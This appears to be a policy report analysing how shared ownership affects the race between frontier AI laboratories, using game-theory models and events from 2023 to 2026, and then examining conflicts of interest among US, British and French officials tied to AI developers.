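*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

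A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A stake in a rival would lower a team's enmity, though Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss shareholdings. At an enmity of 1, a team gets nothing when a rival succeeds. If the team values each dollar of a rival's profit at w dollars, the rival's success is worth w to the team, and enmity falls to 1 − w.

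In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε:

1. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ.
2. It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases. That costs it ε/n.
3. The gain and the cost are equal when s = μ/(en), which is the level every team chooses unless it exceeds 1.

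Safety therefore improves when enmity falls, when there are fewer teams, or when capability matters more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for three teams when μ is 1:

| Profit weight w | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 65% | 74% | 73% |
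| 0.2 | 0.8 | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

The weight of 0.06 found earlier for an investor with 20% of each of two founder-controlled laboratories makes almost no difference, while a weight of 0.5 makes a large one.

Knowing how capable rivals are can raise the risk, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to drop precautions. This matters for ties that carry confidential information as well as profit. If μ is 2 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 50% at full enmity, and a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 42%. If the ties also reveal each team's capability to the others, the chance falls only to 46%, so sharing this information cancels about half the benefit.

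### How much delay would three laboratories accept?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of the race directly. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and are trying to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A larger share gets it there sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

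Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk of catastrophe. A hazard of 1% a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The model's central quantity is V, the amount by which one more month of delay across the industry would cut cumulative hazard. A V of 8.3% means a cut of 0.083 in cumulative hazard.

The other symbols describe what a laboratory gains by arriving early:

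- N is the number of laboratories, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for future profits. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is the value that each laboratory keeps whoever wins it.
- π is the prize's share of the laboratories' combined value, Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets it at 0.5.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against it by 2.5.

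Suppose B is $100 billion and Π is $300 billion, which makes π equal to 0.5. Three evenly matched laboratories each have a one-third chance of the prize, so each is worth $200 billion before discounting and risk. If one speeds up to arrive a month sooner, its chance of winning rises by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion, or 2.5% of its value. In general, this gain is κ(N − 1)π/N. The laboratory also gains r, or 0.25%, because its profits arrive earlier.

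Against this total gain of 2.75%, the laboratory counts only the harm to itself. Its own research produces a third of the industry's hazard, so arriving a month sooner adds V/3 to the risk of losing everything. It stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three laboratories, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing laboratory will delay another month only if V is at least that high.

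A common rule would set the same research share for all three laboratories. None could get ahead, so the prize would give them no reason to hurry. The industry would also take the whole hazard into account and would accept any delay for which V is at least r (0.25% a month).

| | Racing laboratories | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest V that justifies another month | 8.3% | 0.25% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
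| Time to reach the final milestone | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to match. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, racing laboratories accept a month of delay when V is only 1.7%, which is still about seven times the figure under a common rule.

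### Adding shared ownership to the model

The following extension is this report's own and does not appear in Gan's paper. Suppose each laboratory maximises its own payoff plus w times the payoff of each rival. If one of three evenly matched laboratories again speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner, shared ownership changes its calculation in two ways:

1. The extra hazard reduces every laboratory's expected payoff by V/N. The laboratory counts its own loss in full and the losses of its N − 1 rivals at w each. The total cost is (V/N) × [1 + w(N − 1)].
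2. Its better odds of the prize come entirely at its rivals' expense. It counts their loss at w, so its net gain from the prize shrinks to (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π/N.

The gain from earlier profits is still r, because the rivals' arrival dates don't change. Setting cost equal to gain and multiplying by N gives:

V = [Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)]

When w is 0, this reduces to Gan's condition for racing laboratories. When w is 1, the numerator is Nr and the denominator is N, so V equals r, as it does under a common rule.

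Gan solved the model for several other values of V, which makes it possible to estimate the risk at each weight. If a head start counts for half as much, V is 4.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. With only two laboratories, V is 5.0% and the chance is 53%. A weight of 0.2 falls between these cases.

| Profit weight w | V needed to justify another month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
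| 0 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 0.06 | 7.0% | Slightly above 66% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | Between 49% and 53% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | Between 12% and 33% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

A weight of 0.2 therefore slows the race about as much as removing one of the three laboratories. The proportional effect is similar in Gan's lower-risk case, where the same weight reduces V from 1.7% to about 1.1%. Even a weight of 0.06 lowers the risk by several percentage points, more than in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

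Information also has a different effect in Gan's model than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. A shared investor that spread discoveries to every developer might therefore slow the race, while one that revealed only who was ahead might make it more dangerous. In practice, a leak usually reaches only some rivals, unlike the full publication in Gan's model.

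### Competitors that the ties do not reach

The extension assumes that every laboratory gives the same weight to every other, but actual ties are uneven. Suppose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the three laboratories and Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic is the only tie. While all three are still racing at the same speed, the V that Google needs to accept another month falls from 8.3% to about 6.8%, but it stays at 8.3% for Anthropic and OpenAI.

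In Gan's calculations, one laboratory's restraint reduces risk only slightly. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research share from 50% to 10%, the other two cut theirs only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three cut to 10%, the chance falls to 52%. A 13.4% stake would lead Google to make a much smaller cut than a cut to 10%, so it would change the risk by a few percentage points at most.

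When the race is nearly even, one laboratory's restraint makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the value they would keep anyway, and speed up if the prize is relatively small.

A reckless outsider matters even more in Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's incentives determine whether that level can last. Shared ownership among the more cautious players would therefore change nothing. Polborn also finds that adding players beyond two reduces recklessness, whereas in Gan's main case laboratories race harder when there are more of them. The two models therefore differ on whether having fewer developers is safer.

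Chinese developers are the most obvious competitors outside American investors' holdings. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American fund that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't weaken this motive to move fast at either company.

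### Losses that owners do not count

Both race models assume that a catastrophe would hurt the developers, but many serious accidents would leave them in business. Suppose a rushed release causes $100 billion in losses, including $5 billion that the developer pays and $2 billion that its rivals lose because customers stop trusting AI. Even if the developer counts its rivals' losses in full, it considers only $7 billion. Shared ownership gives it no reason to consider the remaining $93 billion, which falls on other people.

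Gan's common rule has the same limitation. It maximises the laboratories' combined value, which leaves out both customers' benefits and losses to everyone else.

Founders' control is an equally serious obstacle. Where founders hold most of the votes and own no part of a rival, w can be zero, and the race then continues at 8.3%. Founders may also want to win for reasons that have little to do with profit, such as believing that their own company would use the technology more responsibly. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model includes those reasons, but a shareholding in a rival reduces only the financial part.

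An experiment supports the idea that people race for more than money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but its risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all encouraged unsafe choices, as did the participants' attitudes to risk. The participants played a simplified game, so their behaviour only suggests how a chief executive would act.

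### Investment can also add a competitor

Shared investors change laboratories' incentives, but they also supply money, which can keep a laboratory in the race when it couldn't otherwise pay for chips and data centres. In Gan's model, V is 5.0% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If investment turns a two-way race into a three-way one, the ties it creates must produce a profit weight of about 0.19 to return V to 5.0%. A weight of 0.06 would leave V at 7.0%.

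This comparison depends on what would have happened without the shared investors. Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere, in which case Amazon's and Google's investments did not add a competitor. But if Anthropic would have dropped out without their money and chips, their stakes probably made the race faster.

OpenAI's plans in September 2026 also show how capital can make restraint harder. Sam Altman said the company would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Postponing the listing may reduce pressure from public shareholders, but $30 billion would still pay for a great deal of computing power.

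### When customers reward safety

Softer competition could reduce spending on everyday safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice damages an agency's reputation or gets the agency fined. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

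An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can win customers from the others. Much of what it gains from those customers is a loss to its competitors, which it doesn't take into account. Tsoy finds that competing businesses therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If common owners persuaded the agencies to maximise that total, the agencies would spend less on safety.

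Suppose three agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that competing agencies would use 29% more safety data than agencies run for their joint profit.

Adding competitors has a different effect from making existing ones compete harder. Each new agency takes business from the others, so every agency has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training, and total investment can fall. Common ownership doesn't change the number of competitors, so it doesn't bring the benefit of having fewer.

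Frontier developers are more like Tsoy's supplier than the travel agencies. A developer may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit of a safer model. A customer's stake in the developer wouldn't necessarily correct this. Amazon sells access to Claude and owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic prospers, but this gives Anthropic no stake in Amazon's profits. To get Anthropic to invest more in safety, Amazon would have to use its influence or offer to pay more for it.

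Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, while Gan's holds spending on safety fixed and ignores ordinary customers, so both results can be correct. Common ownership might make developers more cautious about a disaster that would ruin all of them, but less eager to fix faults that would send customers to a competitor.

### Overlap and pace since 2023

AI developers kept racing as shared ownership spread. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had dozens of investors in common, but developers were still committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

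This history doesn't show that shared investors sped up the race or failed to restrain it. Better models made AI companies more valuable, which attracted more investors and gave each company more reason to hurry. The race might have been even faster without shared investors. More specific evidence comes from three occasions when investors could support or resist restraint.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

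OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its job offers, described earlier, helped him return within five days. Reuters reported during the crisis that some other investors were considering legal action against the board.

The crisis is evidence that an investor without votes can help reverse a board's decision. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the board did not cite a dangerous model or unsafe release as its reason. Microsoft may have wanted to protect its investment, keep its main AI supplier working, or both.

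It also wasn't a test of common ownership, because Google and Amazon had backed Anthropic but not OpenAI, and Microsoft didn't announce its investment in Anthropic until late 2025. Reuters reported that OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging the two companies and that he declined. A merger would have ended their rivalry, but shared investors can't explain the proposal, because it came from a board whose members had no shares in OpenAI.

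### The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised to adopt four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it includes no penalties, timetable or limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

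*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), it grew out of his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. Huang helped gather support, and two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

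Some investors in rival developers signed the accord and others didn't. Nvidia, which owns part of OpenAI and Anthropic, actively promoted it. Microsoft and Amazon also own part of both developers, and their leaders, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord. Neither company signed, though that doesn't prove they opposed it. Meta, where the idea began, isn't among the known large shareholders of either developer.

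Nvidia's support for an accord fits the theory that a common owner prefers cooperation, but its chip business provides a simpler explanation. An accord that reassures the public without limiting development protects demand for Nvidia's chips, while a limit on computing for research would threaten that demand.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from getting ahead. Its audits could reduce risk if they led to more safety work. Gan estimates that raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the laboratories would respond to the lower risk by increasing their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

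A stronger accord might create legal problems. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to limit research would restrict competition more directly, even if it was meant to prevent a disaster.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same phrase.

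### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No particular incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new models to areas including alignment.

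Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Gan's calibration suggests a small effect if no other laboratory follows. If a six-week delay in training delayed the final milestone by six weeks, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%, and Anthropic's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%. If all three laboratories delayed by six weeks, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 72%, and none would lose ground to the others.

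That difference helps explain why Amodei also wants legislation. Ortutay reports that he proposed blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. Such a law would bind competitors that have no financial reason to hold back.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The rise is evidence against the idea that public shareholders always punish caution. But it doesn't show that they value safety for its own sake, since they may have expected the delay to cost little or to make customers trust Anthropic more. Other news that day may also have moved the price. And because the price reflects everyone's trades, it can't show how investors with shares in OpenAI reacted.

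Those investors could have found the delay easier to accept. If it shifted $10 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would lose about $1.45 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain only $180 million on the 1.8% of OpenAI that its first payment bought. Microsoft would gain about $2.3 billion on its OpenAI stake and probably lose far less on Anthropic, so it would have reason to welcome a delay at Anthropic and resist one at OpenAI. No public evidence shows that either company, or any other shared investor, asked Anthropic to delay or objected when it did.

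## What stakes and former jobs tie government officials to AI developers?

Amodei's proposed law would let officials block a model's release. Several people who have shaped AI policy in the United States, Britain and France have invested in AI companies or worked for them, and ethics rules permit most such ties. In 2026 OpenAI also discussed giving the US government a stake in the company.

### The American conflict-of-interest law

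The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. It bars executive branch officials from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official acted wilfully. The president and vice-president are exempt.

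A contract with OpenAI is a particular matter. An export rule for AI chips is also one, because it affects an identifiable industry. Lawyers call this kind a particular matter "of general applicability". A tax cut for every company in the country is too broad to be one. An official with a large holding in Nvidia could work on the tax cut but not on the export rule.

Besides recusal, an official with a conflict has two ways to comply:

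- Divestiture means selling the investment. Full-time officials who have to sell can postpone the capital gains tax.
- A waiver permits the official to take part anyway. Whoever appointed the official can grant one in advance if the investment is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

Temporary advisers have more freedom than full-time officials. A special government employee can work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365 and still draw a private salary, eight Democratic and independent lawmakers explained in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Fortune (2024) noted that these advisers don't have to sell or publicly disclose their assets, although they must recuse themselves from conflicts. But if they do sell, they can't postpone the tax, so divesting is more expensive for them than for full-time officials.

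### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he founded. He received two waivers that March. The first, from the White House counsel, covered "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to The Lever, and the second covered AI.

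The waivers stated that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation. The AI assets he gave up included shares in xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo reported by Axios (2025). Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) adds Amazon. Sacks therefore sold his known holdings in the largest developers, and his remaining holdings were mostly smaller companies in a venture firm's portfolio.

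The Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's collection, 449 of them in companies tied to AI, according to TheWrap. The 449 include companies that use AI in their products, so not all of them are model developers. But many young companies build their products on other companies' models, and they benefit if those models are cheap and face few restrictions.

Nobody outside the government can tell whether the remaining investments were small, because the public filings didn't give their value. The filings also omitted the dates on which Sacks sold the others. Elizabeth Warren made a similar complaint, pointing out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that Sacks's full financial disclosure form was not public. An investment can also be a small share of someone's wealth and still be a large sum. For someone worth $1 billion, 1% is $10 million.

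Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Trump had dismissed that office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

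The lawmakers who wrote to Sacks in September 2025 also questioned how many days he had worked. If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached his 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay below the limit. His term as special adviser ended in March 2026 after 130 non-consecutive days, according to The Daily Signal.

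Sacks then moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which he chairs with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The first 13 members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Marc Andreessen, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Their interests are obvious from the list, and the council can only make recommendations. Conflict-of-interest waivers are easier to grant for advisory committees, because the government need only certify that a member's services outweigh the possible conflict.

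Sacks remained influential after his first job ended. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026 after Sacks passed on concerns from the industry. Sacks had also helped shape a December 2025 order against state AI laws that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser.

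Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a campaign group, accuses Sacks of steering policy to the industry's benefit. There is good evidence that he influenced decisions that affected his investments, but much less that he did so because of them. He has consistently and publicly opposed AI regulation. In recent months he has also opposed the developers when they asked the government to coordinate a slowdown, calling their request regulatory capture.

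*Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) cites a company filing showing that two of Sacks's colleagues at Craft are directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it neither funds nor takes part in the group, and that its employees may join non-profit boards in a personal capacity.

### Sriram Krishnan, Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt

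Sriram Krishnan's documented tie is his former job as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. He later became senior White House policy adviser on AI and helped write the administration's AI action plan. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, he was also part of a team that persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government test their models early.

Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former employer, had invested in xAI. Federal impartiality rules generally bar new officials for a year from working on matters involving a recent employer, but they are less strict about companies in which that employer has invested. An early-access agreement burdens a developer as well as favouring it, so Krishnan's part in the agreement is weak evidence of bias.

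Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that Krishnan planned an outside institution for AI policy, while Bloomberg reported that he would remain an adviser. Krishnan wrote that after a break he would work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI".

Officials who need Senate confirmation usually have to give up more. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Kupor, another Andreessen Horowitz partner, resigned from some of its funds and from several boards before he took over the federal personnel office. That office, however, has far less to do with AI policy than Krishnan's did.

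Elon Musk had the most direct conflict of interest because he controlled xAI while leading the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting project. He was a special government employee from January to May 2025, and his financial disclosure was confidential. The White House press secretary said Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to identify his own conflicts. Musk responded that the department's actions were public and anyone could judge whether they helped his companies.

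Reuters reported in May 2025 that Musk's team was expanding the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, within the government. If so, he was on both sides of a possible sale. By July, after he had left the government, the Defense Department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The department gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contracts with the same limit, so the award alone doesn't suggest special treatment. Musk still controls xAI through SpaceX.

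Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to recommend AI policy. In its final report in March 2021, the commission called for much higher public spending on AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and organisations connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He was also among the first investors in Anthropic, which announced its initial funding round in May 2021, after the final report but before the commission closed that October.

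Schmidt's disclosures to the commission were confidential, so the public learned of these investments from other sources. His spokesperson said he had followed the rules, and ethics experts who criticised the arrangement to CNBC did not say he had broken the law. The commission had 15 members, which limited any one member's influence, but other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

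### Ministers and advisers in Britain and France

Under the Ministerial Code, British ministers must avoid any real or apparent conflict between their duties and private interests. A new minister gives the department's most senior civil servant a list of those interests. The minister may then have to sell an investment, put it in a blind trust or leave some decisions to a colleague. The code is not a statute, and the prime minister decides what happens to a minister who breaks it. Outside advisers declare their interests to the department and agree on terms case by case.

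All three countries also restrict what people do after they leave office:

| Country | How long | What former ministers or senior officials must do | Can the state block a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One or two years for senior officials, or for life on specific cases they handled | Not lobby their old agency, or represent anyone else in those cases | Generally no |
| United Kingdom | Usually two years | Ask for advice before taking a job, and not lobby the government | No, the advice isn't binding |
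| France | Three years | Obtain an opinion from the transparency authority before taking a private-sector job | Yes |

None of these systems normally prevents someone from joining a developer and giving advice behind the scenes.

Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, reportedly including Anthropic, when the British government chose him in June 2023 to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI models. He agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies that built such models or tools to make them safe. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models, and Hogarth was still its chair in 2025. He had publicly argued for slowing the AI race two months before his appointment, which suggests that investors don't always want lenient oversight.

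Matt Clifford had closer ties to start-ups in general than to any frontier developer. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies. He organised Britain's 2023 AI safety summit for the government and then wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. One of the plan's 50 recommendations was to change copyright law so that companies could use more material to train AI, which would help many start-ups as well as the largest developers.

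Critics asked how an investor could write such a plan impartially. The government published Clifford's declaration of interests and said it was managing them under its usual procedures. He became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities that January and left in the summer of 2025 for personal reasons.

Rishi Sunak was prime minister when Microsoft and Anthropic agreed at the 2023 summit to let governments test their models. He took paid advisory posts at both companies in October 2025, fifteen months after he left office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then reviewed former ministers' jobs, warned that each post could appear to give the company unfair access to the government. It told him not to lobby for either company or advise it on government contracts until two years after he left office.

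Sunak said he would advise on economic and geopolitical trends, not on British policy, and would give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded. Donating his pay removes most of the personal financial motive, but not the access that worried the committee. The committee's lobbying ban expired in July 2026, but Parliament's rules still bar members from lobbying for pay. The government abolished the committee days after it published its advice to Sunak, and the prime minister's ethics adviser now reviews former ministers' jobs.

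Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. A year later he helped found Mistral, France's leading model developer, as an adviser and shareholder. French newspapers reported that he had paid €176 for shares worth about €23 million by the end of 2023. In autumn 2023 he argued publicly that the European Union's AI Act should have lighter rules for models like Mistral's, while sitting on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

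France's transparency authority restricted O's contacts with his former colleagues for three years, until 2025. He denied any conflict of interest and said he had kept to those conditions. France pushed for lighter rules during the negotiations, but so did Germany and Italy, and the French government had its own reasons to protect a national company.

### Moves in and out of the safety institutes

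The American and British safety institutes recruit researchers from the companies whose models they test. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, then left in 2021 to found a research organisation. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but resigned in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

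The trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, so after Christiano resigned, the only remaining concern was about loyalties and shared opinions. VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to his appointment because they associated him with effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These critics expected him to be too worried about such risks, not too lenient towards OpenAI or Anthropic.

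Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models before release. She left the institute in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic, where she leads work on uses of AI in areas such as health and education. Her agreement with OpenAI makes it less likely that she favoured Anthropic, but a director who expects to work in the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with all the developers.

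In Britain, the best-known moves have been from AI developers to the institute. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung came from OpenAI to become its chief technology officer, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The private organisations that test models recruit from the same small group of people.

### Is the expertise available elsewhere?

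Defenders of such appointments usually argue that most people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Stanford University's AI Index found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. Universities can rarely afford to train models of that size, so a career academic may never have seen how a developer prepares a release. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, a high salary for the civil service but much less than a frontier developer might pay. If it refused to hire anyone who had worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, it would struggle to check those companies' claims.

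The shortage of people with AI expertise is a better reason to accept an official's former job than a current investment. Officials can't shed their memories or friendships, but Hogarth could sell his shares and bring the same knowledge to the government. Sacks's position was harder in one respect, because shares in private companies are difficult to sell and partners in a venture fund can't always sell their stakes. That explains why he might need a waiver for particular holdings, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't learn what they were worth.

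A safety institute needs people who can run experiments on unreleased models, while a council that gives general advice on science policy, such as PCAST, has more candidates to choose from. Taylor (2026) pointed out in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of PCAST's first members were current or former chief executives of technology companies and that university scientists were nearly absent. A shortage of experts can't fully explain that choice of members.

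### The US government as a shareholder

The largest potential tie would be a stake held by the government itself. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Nusca (2026) reported that Sacks opposed the idea and called government equity a "stupidity tax".

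Reports in early July said Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. At the valuation from OpenAI's 2026 funding round, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5% each too, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

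A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump left the possibility open in a TIME interview published on 1 October. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No agreement with either company had become public by early December.

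Altman argues that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. If AI makes a few companies enormously valuable while replacing other people's work, a public fund could return some of that value to those people. Trump made a similar case in June, saying that a stake would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Shares could also give the government votes and information, although the terms might exclude both. When the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters and took no board seat.

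A government stake in OpenAI could conflict with the government's role in helping decide which models the public can use. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes its growing role in the release of the most powerful models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, then lifted them. If the government had already owned part of OpenAI, Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether the controls were meant to protect the public or the investment. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same regulatory conflict.

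Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and nothing of Anthropic. If officials delayed an Anthropic model and that moved $10 billion of value to OpenAI, the government's shares would gain $500 million, which is trivial next to the federal budget. But the gain might matter more to officials who had promised voters a dividend from OpenAI.

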